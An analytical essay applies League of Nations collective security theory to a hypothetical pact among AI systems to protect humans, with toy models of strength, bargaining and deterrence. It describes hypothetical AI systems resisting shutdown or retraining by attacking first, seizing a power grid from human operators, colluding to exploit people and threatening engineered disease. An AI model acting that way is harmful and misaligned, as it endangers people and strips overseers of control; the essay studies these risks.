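# Collective security pacts as a model for protecting humans among many AI systems

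## What a collective security pact among AI systems would promise

In a collective security pact, all members promise to act together against any member that commits a defined violation. So far the members have been states and the violation has been war. The modern idea dates from the First World War, and the best-known attempt at it is the League of Nations. The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, came into force in January 1920, but it did not prevent the wars of the 1930s.

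The same kind of pact could in principle bind AI systems. Several powerful systems, with different developers and goals, would each promise to act against any of them that harmed humanity. No such pact exists. The idea is worth considering because people may one day live among AI systems they cannot restrain, and other AI systems may then be the only parties strong enough to stop them.

### Collective security and its rivals

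In *The balance of power revisited* (1989), the political scientist Inis Claude looked back on his 1962 book and named three leading approaches to managing power among states: balance of power, collective security and world government.

Under a balance of power, states form and drop alliances as needed to stop any one state from dominating the rest. Because there are no rules to break, a state draws opposition for its strength rather than its conduct, and a small aggressor may draw none. Under world government, the opposite extreme, states let a central authority with its own police make decisions about war. Stromberg, in *Collective Security*, places a collective security pact between the two, as a "halfway house" on the way to world government. Advocates of such pacts liked to compare them to a posse, the band of settlers who chased criminals before formal government arrived. The comparison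 also shows a weakness, since a posse has no employees and nobody chases the criminals if the settlers stay home.

A collective defence alliance such as NATO looks more similar, because its members also promise to help whoever comes under attack, but it guards against outsiders. The historian Alan Sharp (2013) reduces collective security to two commitments: members give up using force to settle quarrels among themselves, and they agree to fight, as a last resort, any member that breaks this promise. *Collective security*, a chapter in the 2005 edition of the law book *War, Aggression and Self-Defence*, calls the pact "introverted" and the alliance "extroverted". It adds that allies act in self-defence at their own discretion, while a collective security system acts on the decision of a common body.

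Many people use "collective security" more loosely than this and apply it to NATO. In *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support*, Walt (2025) separates the traditional version, in which the major powers unite against any country that breaks the peace, from more modest arrangements such as arms control treaties and ordinary alliances. Walt argues that the traditional version cannot have died because "it was never alive." It requires more trust and selflessness than exist in world politics. The traditional version is still the relevant one for AI, because the attacker would be one of the systems inside the pact.

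### The parts of a pact in the League Covenant

A collective security pact needs members, a protected party, a trigger and a response. The League of Nations Covenant set these out in several articles, three of which are the most important.

Article 10 protects the League's members, who undertook "to respect and preserve as against external aggression the territorial integrity" and political independence of every member. Respecting another member's territory only requires a state to stay out of it, while preserving that territory requires the state to act when a third state invades. The article doesn't specify what action the state must take, and adds only that the Council, the League's smaller executive body, "shall advise" on it.

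Under Article 11, any war or threat of war is "a matter of concern to the whole League", whether or not it directly affects a given member, and any member can have the Council summoned at once. The League would then take whatever action seemed "wise and effectual", but the article does not commit members to any particular action.

Article 16 defines both the trigger and the response. The trigger, a resort to war "in disregard of its covenants under Articles 12, 13 or 15", is narrower than Article 10 suggests. Those three articles mostly set out a procedure: members had to take a dispute to arbitration, a court or the Council, then wait three months after the ruling before fighting. If the Council could not agree on a report, Article 15 left each member free to take whatever action it thought necessary. An aggressor that followed the procedure could therefore go to war without triggering Article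 16.

A member that triggered the pact would "ipso facto be deemed to have committed an act of war" against all the others. The others agreed to cut off trade, finance and personal dealings with it immediately, to support each other through the losses that sanctions would cause them, and to let each other's troops pass through their territory. The Council had to recommend what military forces each government should contribute, but governments were not obliged to follow the recommendation.

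That wording was weaker than Wilson's earlier draft, under which, as Sharp recounts, a member that broke its covenant would automatically "become at war with" all the others. Wilson's Secretary of State, Robert Lansing, pointed out that only Congress could take the United States into a war. Under the final text, the member was instead "deemed to have committed an act of war", which let each of the others choose how to respond. The British negotiator Robert Cecil asked, "Yes, but do any of us mean it?" when Wilson insisted on Article 10.

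Article 16 also did not specify who would judge whether a violation had happened. In 1921 the Assembly, where every member had a vote, adopted an amendment that called for the Council to give an opinion on that question and allowed the Council to postpone sanctions for particular members. The U.S. State Department's annotated edition, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, still lists the amendment as pending ratification.

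### The AI version

In the AI version, the members are AI systems that can act on their own and penalize one another, and the protected party is humanity. The trigger is any harm on a list that somebody would have to write, such as killing people or taking away their control of things they need to live. The response is a sanction, meaning any penalty the other members impose on the violator, from refusing to trade computing power with it to shutting it down by force. Under Sharp's two commitments, which carry over almost unchanged, each system promises not to harm humans in the listed ways and to act against any other system that does.

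An AI pact would need a provision like Article 17 of the Covenant for systems that never signed, which would be a problem from the start because developers keep building new ones. Under Article 17, the League would invite a non-member state to accept the obligations of membership for the length of a dispute. If the state refused and attacked a member, Article 16 applied to it anyway.

Several writers have described similar ideas without proposing a treaty. Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* observes that police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and that people will likewise need AI to protect themselves from AI. An essay in a collection from Imagining the Digital Future (2026) suggests that synthetic beings might hold each other accountable through the kind of rivalry that already keeps lawyers, businesses and scientists in check. A pact goes further than rivalry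 because its members promise to act against a wrongdoer even when they have nothing to gain from it.

AI agents have at least imitated the process of writing rules for themselves. Jang's *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* describes a social network for AI agents, which humans may only observe. Over a million agents registered within days, and some were soon drafting a constitution for self-governance, while also inventing a parody religion. A draft constitution on a chat site is much weaker than a promise to punish whoever harms people, and none of these agents had to give anything up to uphold it.

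An AI pact to protect humans would differ from the League mainly in whom it protects. League members protected one another, so a government that sent help to a distant victim could tell its voters that their own country might be attacked next and would then be owed the same help. Humans would be outside the group that enforces the AI pact. No member will ever be in humanity's position, so a system that defends people doesn't earn a claim to the same defence. AI systems might well make a pact to protect each other, which would be ordinary collective security, but it would cover humans only if the members chose to add them.

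The Covenant made one promise to people outside the League's membership, and it is a discouraging precedent. Article 22 covered former German and Ottoman territories whose peoples it described as "not yet able to stand by themselves", and it called their well-being "a sacred trust of civilisation". The League placed each territory under a member state, the Mandatory, which had to send the Council an annual report for review by a permanent commission. But the sanctions in Article 16 applied only when a state went to war in breach of the procedures for settling disputes between states. A Mandatory that mistreated the people in its charge would not have triggered them, and the heaviest penalty it faced under the Covenant was expulsion from the League.

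Humans would also have little to bargain with. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that agreements between humans and AI rest on a balance of power, and that strong imbalances between human groups have generally gone badly for the weaker side. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) similarly concludes from a formal model of bargaining that once AI no longer depends on people for labour, chips or electricity, people's only leverage is their ability to impose costs if bargaining fails. The paper also recommends drawing monitors from outside the population of AIs they monitor, whereas the members of a pact would police each other.

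### Ten systems and a power grid

Suppose there are ten AI systems, A to J, ranked from strongest to weakest. Strength here means the capacity to act and to harm others. The strength figures are invented and add up to 100.

| System | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 30 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

All ten have signed the pact. B then takes over the electricity grid and the water pumps of a large region, locks out the human operators and diverts the power to its own data centres. Hospitals fall back on generators, and the taps run dry. The other nine systems lose nothing, because their power comes from elsewhere and B offers to keep trading with them as before.

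If the ten lived under a balance of power, A and C would ask whether the extra electricity made B a danger to *them*. If it raised B's strength from 20 to 21, they might reasonably do nothing, and C might keep worrying about A, which has hurt nobody. A defence alliance among C to J would respond if B attacked one of its eight members, but the people without water are not members. A world government would send a police force stronger than B. Under the collective security pact, all nine others would be obliged to respond, and if they all did, their combined strength would be 80 against B's 20.

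Humans might try to manage the balance of power themselves by playing the AI systems off against each other. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mentions this strategy and adds that such interactions are difficult to formalize. The strategy would also require some skill, and the people in the example would have to carry it out just after losing their electricity.

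### When the idea matters

The pact is useful only in a multipolar future, where several AI systems of comparable power exist and none dominates, because a system that controlled everything would have no other systems to sign with. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) calls a future with one such system "AI monotheism" and a lasting plurality of systems "AI polytheism".

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, offer a simple model of which future to expect. They assume that the first power-seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI) will try to disable all potential rivals before they can stop it. It needs some time to prepare and carry out the attack, the attack time *AT*. The next system starts later by a lag *LT* and needs a defence time *DT* to protect itself. Both systems take equally long to become capable of attack or defence, so that period cancels out,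 and the first system ends up alone whenever

*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

The probability of a single winner depends heavily on the lag. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the probability falls to about 0.3 per cent. The two philosophers tentatively consider a multipolar future safer for humanity, partly because small parties can have influence inside coalitions, though they warn that people could become civilian casualties of fighting among AIs. But they also make a provisional case that defence takes longer than attack and that the lag exceeds the attack time. Either condition alone produces a single winner, so on those estimates the ten systems in the example would not coexist long enough to sign a pact.

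Other evidence is mixed. A paper from Chatham House argues that trends of 2025 and early 2026 may lead to a more multipolar and fragmented AI industry, which one or two actors would find harder to dominate. More developers close to the frontier should mean shorter lags, although their systems could still differ in strength. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers it "a hard call" whether a single dominant AI will emerge, and counts that uncertainty against any plan that needs several AIs to coordinate. That seems fair, since a pact would not help if one AI became dominant.

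Such a pact also matters only if AI systems can act independently of their developers. As long as a company can redirect its system or switch it off, the system can keep a promise only if the company consents, so the agreement that counts is one among companies or governments. For this situation, *Formal Analysis* recommends international agreements, verification of AI systems and perhaps jointly monitored off-switches, so that no human faction gains by unleashing an AGI against another. A pact among the systems themselves adds something once they can keep a promise against their developers' wishes, but by then they can also break one against their developers' wishes. *Human-AI Mutualism* advises people to build any device for binding AI while they can still stop the move to stronger systems that no longer depend on humans, since the AI would set the terms of any device built later.

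## Why AI systems might or might not include humans

In the power-grid example, nine AI systems would have to confront B over a loss none of them suffered. A system that cares about people might do so anyway, but one that doesn't would need a selfish reason. Several writers have looked for such a reason in the rules AI systems would need among themselves, in trade with people, or in rivalry between the systems.

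### One law for robots and people

Most of the roughly two dozen participants at a workshop thought it very important that future robots have the right values. The economist Robin Hanson (2009) disagreed in *Prefer Law to Values*. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for a place where they could earn a living and where nobody would rob or kill them, rather than compare how the inhabitants answer a survey about values. A retiree would worry less about the job market but just as much about safety. Hanson thinks people will be in the retiree's position once robots are vastly more capable than they are, because people will have little to sell and will depend on robots respecting their property. He thinks people could still prosper if robots use "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people.

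Commenters objected that robots might simply exterminate everyone. Hanson's reply the next day, *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, explains why a robot might want to keep the shared law. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be next, and nobody can tell where it would end. Organizing a majority to rob a small group takes effort, so the group must own enough to make it worthwhile. Once organized, the majority can do it again more easily. Everyone who joins the first robbery therefore has more reason to fear being robbed later, and Hanson counts that fear as a further deterrent to the first.

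If this is right, AI systems would have the same motive as League members, who feared being attacked next. C would act against B to uphold a rule that also keeps B out of C's data centres. The weakest systems would have the strongest motive, because they have the most to fear if stronger systems are allowed to take what they like. A would have the least reason to act. This is a problem because the five weakest systems, F to J, have a combined strength of only 20, the same as B's.

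Hanson's conditions are that robots stay well integrated into society and gain power gradually, peacefully and always within the law. A well-integrated group hears early about plans to attack it, can retaliate, and has friends and business partners who would suffer from its destruction. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore advises against treating uploads (human minds copied onto computers) as property or banishing them to space or the seas.

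### The farmer and the hen

On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the shared-law argument. They argue that AI systems could respect one another's property and ignore ours without contradiction, just as people who see a man take eggs from a hen in his barn don't conclude that he is a thief. AI systems would probably prefer this, since the alternative is to pretend that slow and comparatively stupid creatures own almost everything on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people did not respect the property of dodos or, until fairly recently, that of people from other cultures.

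The treatment of other cultures is the better evidence, because those victims could speak, trade and sign treaties, and the people who robbed them still kept laws among themselves. Hanson's comparison with retirees also has a weakness, since workers leave retirees' savings alone partly because they expect to retire, and no AI system expects to become human. An AI system might expect to become obsolete, though. Developers keep building new systems, so A may be in J's position next year, and it would then want a rule that protects the weak. But a rule that protects only weak *AI systems* would serve A just as well and require A to give up less.

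The dispute therefore depends on whether other AI systems would treat harm to humans as a warning about their own safety. They might if they knew little about each other, because B's treatment of people would then be some of the best evidence C had about B's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have better evidence, because they may be able to inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can check them, or jointly build a third system that both trust. C might inspect B, learn that B robs humans but would never rob an AI system, and stop worrying.

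Harming humans reveals more about a system if it had promised not to. The farmer never promised his neighbours to leave the eggs alone, but if he had, taking them would show the neighbours that he breaks promises, even if they cared nothing for hens. B did sign the pact, so it broke its word to nine other systems when it seized the grid. This gives the pact some force of its own, but only if the nine wanted B to keep that promise. If they all think nobody has to follow the clause about humans, they learn little from B's breach about how it will behave under the clauses they care about. The argument also doesn't explain why they would sign such a clause in the first place.

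It also matters who owns the hen. Taking eggs from another farmer's barn is theft because that farmer minds. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that human law protects pets and some ecosystems on a similar basis, because people value them. If C cared about the people in B's region, or depended on what they made, B would harm C by harming them. Rules among AI systems might then protect those people for C's sake, but their safety would depend on C's strength.

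Finally, humans would have to be able to take part in whatever legal system the AIs use. Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that this requires little. Strangers can keep the peace through contracts and treaties, whatever their values, if they know what behaviour to expect and can translate each other's languages. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, doubts that humans and AI would have enough in common. Agreements to limit war rely on things that both sides have and expect each other to respect, such as civilians, cities and borders. AI systems may have none of these, so humans couldn't offer to spare them in return for AIs sparing human ones. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems physical territory so that the two sides have something in common.

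Goldstein also describes how AI systems might police themselves by raising money for forces that protect ordinary AI systems "from rogue human and AI agents". Such a force would be a first step towards collective security among AIs, but it would treat humans as potential violators and would not protect them.

### What people can sell

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, by a sceptic who partly came round to Hanson's view, begins with a simple test. At first glance, a stronger party would take people's property whenever

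*V* − *C* > *P*,

where *V* is the value of the property, *C* the cost of stealing it and *P* the value of whatever its owners might produce with it. Hanson's fear of being next adds to *C*. People would also be safer if *P* were higher, that is, if they were worth more as trading partners than as victims.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to encourage such trade by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injury. Today an AI system is its developer's property. A developer whose system pursues the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, which gives a capable system a reason to attack first, and people then have a reason to attack before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game, with the humans' payoff first in each pair:

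| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5000 instead of 3000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1000 instead of nothing if the other side does. Both sides therefore attack and get 1000 each, although they would have had 3000 each if neither had attacked. A contract not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it against the winner.

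But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and in the model each side gains 3 from such a trade. Either side could still attack and gain 5,000, but that would end the trading, and 1,667 trades yield more (3 × 1,667 = 5,001).

The calculation leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein remark that discounting would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed, but it can also make any number insufficient. If each exchange is worth only a fraction *δ* of the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5000 only when *δ* is above 0.9994. A system that made thousands of exchanges a day could easily discount that little between exchanges, but one that made a few each year might not.

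Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from war, peace is not certain. A side that expects an attack should also attack, because it then gets 1000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AI systems legal rights would signal that people intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between human groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between them today. But an advanced AI might replace human work more completely than either of these groups could replace the other's.

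Trade might continue for a while even after AI systems surpass people at every task. A system with limited computing power gains by spending it on the most valuable work and paying people to do the rest, such as maintaining server farms. This reason to trade disappears if people cannot do any work that would otherwise take up much of the system's resources, or if they use up something it is short of, such as energy. Salib and Goldstein make an exception for the most powerful systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and would risk nothing by attacking them. Legal rights would not change how those systems behave.

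The game has only two players, humans and AI, so it can explain why an AI system would leave people alone but not why it would stop another system from harming them. Trade would give systems a reason to intervene if several of them bought from the same people. If C had been buying components from the region that B blacked out, C would have lost money and might have joined a response. But C would have a reason to protect only its own suppliers, and B could remove that reason by offering to supply the components instead.

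### Several AI systems instead of one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support their preference for a multipolar future with a thought experiment. Suppose each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one system takes over, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. If many systems coexist, about 10 per cent of them will be aligned, and that may be enough for people to survive. With ten systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

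That figure assumes the ten chances are independent. They may not be, because developers use similar training methods, so a flaw that misaligns one system could misalign them all. The aligned system might be A, with a strength of 30, or J, with a strength of 2. If it is J, people's safety depends mostly on how the other nine behave.

Competition might restrain those nine even if they care nothing for people. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models several equally strong superintelligences, each able to rob the people in its own area without fear of human punishment. People can move part of their production to a rival's area. A superintelligence that takes everything gets a large amount *S* at once and a small income *s* in every later period, because its victims leave. If it "skims", taking little enough that people stay, it gets a moderate income *T*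 in every period. Skimming pays at least as well when

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where *δ* again measures patience. With invented values of *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, the superintelligence skims if *δ* is at least one half. Thompson expects superintelligences to be patient because they have no natural lifespan.

A superintelligence would skim only if people still produced something worth having. If it could earn just as much from the land without them, *s* would be no lower than *T*, and it would not skim, however patient it was. The threat to leave also fails if the superintelligences collude, because people then have nowhere better to go. Thompson argues that a patient monopolist would still tax people instead of taking everything, so that they kept producing, but competition would no longer protect them.

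AI systems that can coordinate well enough to punish a system that breaks a pact can also coordinate on how much each of them takes from people. Because a pact protects people only if the systems cooperate, it would be hard to also rely on competition, which protects people only while the systems fail to cooperate.

### How much leverage people need

Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* provides a bargaining model for testing these hopes. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, with a share *x* going to humans and 1 − *x* to the AI. If humans get enough to maintain the labour and infrastructure the AI relies on, it turns each unit of resources into *κ* units of whatever it wants. Otherwise it produces only a fraction *θ* as much. *θ* therefore measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without people to 1 if it does not need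 them. If bargaining fails, the AI carries on alone and also loses a fraction *γ* of its full output to the damage people can do.

People need a share *x*ₕ of resources to be as well off as they were before AI. This share may be small, because AI makes the resources people hold more productive. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, people need a tenth of the resources if AI makes those resources ten times as productive.

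Now suppose the AI does not care about people. It gets *κ*(1 − *x*) if it agrees to give them *x*, and *κ*(*θ* − *γ*) if bargaining fails. It will prefer an agreement only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ* + *γ*. An agreement can therefore leave people better off than before AI only if

*x*ₕ < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

An AI would accept a human share only if it is smaller than people's leverage, which is the AI's dependence on them plus the share of its output it would lose in a conflict with them. Suppose people need a share of 0.1 and could destroy 2 per cent of the AI's output. An AI that is 80 per cent independent would accept any human share below 0.22, so a good agreement is possible. An AI that is 95 per cent independent would accept only shares below 0.07, which would leave people worse off than before AI.

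Capability, *κ*, cancels out of the condition, but it still matters indirectly. If people can do only a fixed amount of damage, *γ* shrinks as the AI's output grows, and Mohseni assumes that a more capable AI will also be more independent. Even if the condition is met, an AI with much more bargaining power may give people only what it takes to keep them working. Competition between AI systems for human partners would raise people's share, but only up to 1 − *θ*, the value of what they contribute, and it cannot make AI systems need their work.

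A reliable pact would increase *γ*. If nine other systems were sure to punish B for harming people, conflict with them would do B great harm even if the people were helpless. Mohseni agrees that laws would protect people if those laws still bound an AI after people had lost their leverage. But unless the constraint is built into the AI, another AI has to enforce the laws, and people's safety then depends on whether that AI cares about them.

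### When only some AI systems care

Mohseni represents care as a weight *α*, between 0 and 1, that an AI places on human wellbeing, with the remaining 1 − *α* on its own goal. When several AI systems care to some degree, care becomes a public good. Whatever one system gives to people benefits all the others that care, so each prefers to let another give. In equilibrium, a system gives something only if every system that cares more about people gives everything it has.

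The systems that give also fall behind. If AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep, the less generous ones gain an ever larger share of the total. Mohseni proves that people's share then falls to *x*ₕ or below in finite time if even one system with any resources has a weight *α* no higher than

*κ* / (*κ* + *u*′),

where *u*′ is the benefit to people of a little more resources when they have exactly *x*ₕ. With *κ* = 100 and resources ten times as productive in human hands as before AI, this threshold is about 0.96, although the exact number depends on the units in which one measures the two payoffs. The threshold approaches 1 if AI capability grows much faster than human productivity. If the two grow at the same rate, it stays below 1, so the result is less severe if AI also makes people much more productive.

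One well-aligned system is therefore not enough in this model, and neither is the aligned 10 per cent that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine. Those systems would give resources to people while the others kept theirs and grew, unless sanctions on the less caring systems offset this advantage. As a sanction, a caring system could refuse to trade with any system that harms people. This might take fewer of its resources than supporting the victims, and it would give even an indifferent system a reason to leave people alone. The effect would depend on who refused, since B would lose a great deal if A stopped trading with it but very little if only J did.

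## The conditions collective security needs

Inis Claude did much to define collective security, but in 1992 he wrote that he had decided some thirty years earlier that putting the theory into practice was "not a possibility to be taken seriously". *False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994/95) quotes him and counts six serious tests of the League of Nations in the 1930s, all of which the League failed. It also finds that even scholars who favour collective security have grave doubts about it. Most of these doubts concern how many conditions must hold at once. AI systems would face the same conditions, though they might meet some of them more easily than states have.

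### What the theory requires

Claude's *Collective Security as an Approach to Peace* divides the conditions into objective and subjective ones. The objective conditions concern the world the members live in. That world should contain several great powers of similar strength, and every state should belong to the pact, since any state might become the aggressor. States should also have disarmed on a large scale and should depend on each other economically, so that sanctions hurt. The subjective conditions concern what the members think. Members must treat a distant attack as their own problem, give up some control over their armed forces, and act against any aggressor, including a friend.

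States must also trust the pact. Mearsheimer considers this the most important condition, because a state that relies on the pact and gives up its alliances will be in danger if nobody comes to help. He thinks the theory never explains how states would learn to trust one another. It assumes that some states will turn aggressive, and nobody can tell in advance which.

In *Expanding the UN's Collective Security System*, Charron draws seven elements of an ideal system from the scholars Claude and Mumulla Naidu, and argues that the system fails if any one is missing. One objection to such strict conditions is that they make collective security "feasible only when it is also unnecessary", because states that met them all would never attack each other. Mearsheimer calls this objection unfair, since a pact exists to deal with a few aggressors and needs most of its members to be peaceful, but not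 all. He thinks it could probably handle at most two aggressive major powers at a time, and expects trouble even then.

An AI pact would work only under a similar range of conditions. If every system were safe, people would not need the pact, and if most systems were ready to harm people, it would collapse. If only one system in ten shared humanity's values, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, a pact could survive only if most of the other nine kept the rule for reasons of their own.

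### Strength spread among several members

No member should be so strong that the others cannot coerce it. Filippo Andreatta's doctoral thesis *Collective Security* (1996) concludes that the number of great powers affects this irregularly. With many powers, a coalition can contain the strongest one, as coalitions did against Napoleon. With a single dominant power, the pact can still work against everyone else if that power supports it, but nobody can enforce the pact against the dominant power itself.

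Collective security works worst when two powers dominate. Nobody could have stopped the Soviet Union in Hungary in 1956, or the United States in the Dominican Republic in 1965, without risking a nuclear war. Each also suspected the other's offers to help. When the Soviet Union offered the United Nations an airborne division for peacekeeping in the Middle East in 1973, the United States responded with a nuclear alert.

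At the end of 2026, a few companies build the most capable AI systems, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the lead. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. This looks fairly close to the several great powers that Inis Claude thought collective security needs. But a system's strength also depends on how much computing power it can use, so two equally clever systems may differ greatly in what they can do to each other.

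Counting the members is also hard. A developer can run one model as a million copies, which share the same training and therefore tend to act alike. If something in that training leads one copy to harm people, the others may do the same or decline to stop it. In a pact, they are closer to one member than to a million. Suppose A, D and G, from the earlier example of ten systems, all run on the same model. Their combined strength is 45 out of 100, although none has more than 30. Open-weight models spread AI among many users, but those users may all be running the same few models. Users can retrain their copies, which makes the copies less alike but also harder to predict.

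Developers also have unreleased models, so other members may not know how strong a system is. Suppose B appears to have a strength of 20 but has 40. A, with 30, might confront B alone, believing it had a comfortable advantage, and lose.

### How many members have to join

The members willing to act must together be clearly stronger than the violator, a condition called preponderance. Mearsheimer contrasts this with the balance of power, under which an aggressor usually faces a coalition only just large enough to win. A much stronger coalition is more likely to deter the aggressor.

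Let *v* be the violator's share of total strength, and suppose the coalition must be *r* times as strong as the violator. The others hold 1 − *v* between them. If members holding a fraction *f* of that strength join, they are strong enough when

*f*(1 − *v*) = *rv*.

With *r* = 1.5, stopping a violator that has 10 per cent of all strength takes a coalition with 15 per cent, which is a sixth of what the others have. Stopping a violator that has 40 per cent takes a coalition with 60 per cent, so everyone else must join. In general, the pact cannot stop a violator whose share exceeds 1/(1 + *r*).

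The formula assumes that a coalition is as strong as the sum of its members. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions*, which estimates a model from data on international disputes, argues that coalitions of states are weaker than this because partners compete with each other and leave the effort to others. The last column below shows what happens if each member contributes only half its strength, a figure chosen for illustration.

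| Violator's share of strength | Share of the others' strength needed | Share needed if they contribute half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 33% |
| 20% | 38% | 75% |
| 30% | 64% | more than all |
| 40% | 100% | more than all |

In the power-grid example, B has a strength of 20, so if B broke the pact, the others would need 30. A could provide that alone, as could C, D and E together. If A broke the pact, the others would need 45 of their combined 70. Without B, C to J would have 50, only 5 more than they needed. If A and B broke the pact together, the remaining eight would need 75 but have only 50. This is why the theory depends on what Claude called the "lonely aggressor".

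By the same arithmetic, the pact depends heavily on its strongest member. While A is willing to act, the pact can easily stop any other system, and the weakest members hardly matter. Adding more weak members may not improve deterrence. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) models a great power and its partners defending the status quo when only each defender knows how much it would lose by fighting. Whether a larger coalition deters better depends on how far the great power dominates it. Increasing the coalition's capability has the opposite effect from increasing its size, so a pact that adds both members and strength may gain less deterrence than its members expect.

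### Members that grow

A state's share of world power usually changes over decades, but an AI system's share could change within months. The ratio *v*/(1 − *v*) compares a system's strength with everyone else's combined. With *r* = 1.5, a system becomes too strong for the pact once this ratio passes 2/3. A system with 10 per cent of total strength starts at 1/9, so it would have to grow sixfold relative to the others. B starts at 1/4 and would have to grow about 2.7-fold, while A starts at 3/7 and would have to grow only about 1.6-fold.

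Suppose one system doubles its strength every four months while the rest double theirs every eight. Its strength relative to the others then doubles every eight months. A would be too strong for the pact in about five months, B in about eleven, and a system that began with 10 per cent in about twenty-one. If all systems grew at the same rate, however fast, their shares would stay the same. The danger arises when one system gains strength faster than the others, for example by improving itself or taking over a power grid.

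Enforcement would therefore have to be quick. Mearsheimer notes that the United States needed more than six months to assemble the coalition that freed Kuwait from Iraq. At the growth rates above, A would be out of reach by then. AI systems could presumably negotiate much faster than governments, but they would still need to have computing power and access ready.

A more basic difficulty is that the pact doesn't forbid a member from growing stronger. A system could obey the pact until it held 41 per cent of all strength and then do as it liked, whereas under a balance of power the others would have had a reason to act sooner. Naidu's answer for states, which Charron reports, is universal disarmament or, more practically, arms control. The AI equivalent would be a limit on how much computing power any one system may use, and exceeding it would itself violate the pact. The limit would have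 to be well below 40 per cent, and below 25 per cent if members contribute only half their strength. In the ten-system example, A already exceeds 25 per cent, so the strongest member would have to give up some computing power before the pact began.

### Systems outside the pact

Universal membership is probably unachievable for AI, since anyone who retrains an open-weight model can produce a system that never agreed to the pact. But not every system has to join for the arithmetic to work. If F to J stayed out of the pact and remained neutral, A, C, D and E would have 60 against B's 20. If all five outsiders joined B, the violators would have 40, and the same four members would have exactly the 60 they needed.

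Mearsheimer objects that a state that stays on the sidelines may be peaceful now but turn to conquest later, after growing stronger while others fought. This objection is stronger for AI systems that grow quickly. Still, a pact could tolerate many small outsiders as long as they did not all act alike.

Some violators could resist a much stronger coalition. Andreatta adds the condition that weapons of mass destruction must not have spread, because few states would risk a nuclear attack on their own cities to help a distant victim. An AI system might similarly threaten to destroy the data centres of whoever acted against it, or threaten people directly, for example with an engineered disease. A threat to people would deter the members that cared most about them, while members that didn't care would have little reason to act anyway. Preponderance solves this problem only if the coalition can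 disable the violator before it carries out its threat.

### Accepting an order in which people own things

Members have to want to preserve the order that the pact protects. Kissinger, in *Diplomacy*, thinks collective security works only if the relevant nations "share nearly identical views". Andreatta allows for some members wanting moderate changes, as long as most believe they would lose something if the order broke down. He also notes that a state with no aggressive plans can still be useless to the pact if it doesn't care what happens to other states. His example is the United States in the two decades after the Treaty of Versailles.

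In the AI version, the order to be defended is one in which people own almost everything and may decide which systems keep running. A system that wants those resources for itself has a motive to overturn that order, even if it behaves patiently and politely. A system that wants nothing from people resembles the United States after Versailles, which stayed out of the League of Nations. Developers who build harmless systems would therefore not yet have built good members of a pact.

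Defending the existing order can also be wrong. Mearsheimer mentions Vietnam's 1979 invasion of Cambodia, which removed Pol Pot's murderous regime. If B had seized the grid to stop a government from massacring people in the region, a pact that punished every seizure would have protected that government. The members could write exceptions for such cases, but a violator would be sure to claim that one applied.

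Friendships and feuds between members also make collective security harder, since members must act against whoever breaks the rule. Mearsheimer finds it hard to imagine the United States using force against Britain or Israel, whatever other countries decided. Andreatta says that before 1914, France would never have helped Germany against Russia while Germany held Alsace-Lorraine. An AI system has no such history of its own, but it may inherit one from its developer. As long as companies and governments control their systems, a system built in one country may refuse to help a rival country's system punish another, and two systems from the same company may protect each other.

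### Enough danger, but not too much

States' willingness and ability to defend others tend to move in opposite directions. States have forces to spare when the world is calm, but see little reason to use them far from home. As danger grows, they see the reason but need the forces for themselves. Collective security is therefore possible only at levels of danger between these extremes. Andreatta finds examples of both problems between the world wars. In the early 1920s, governments wanted to save money and stay out of minor quarrels. By the late 1930s, the British Admiralty repeatedly said that the navy could not restrain Japan or Italy and also guard against Germany.

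AI systems could face the same problem if they compete for chips, electricity or customers. If competition were fierce, a system that spent computing power on enforcement would fall behind, so each member would have a reason to leave enforcement to the others. Milder competition would let a system help enforce the pact without falling behind.

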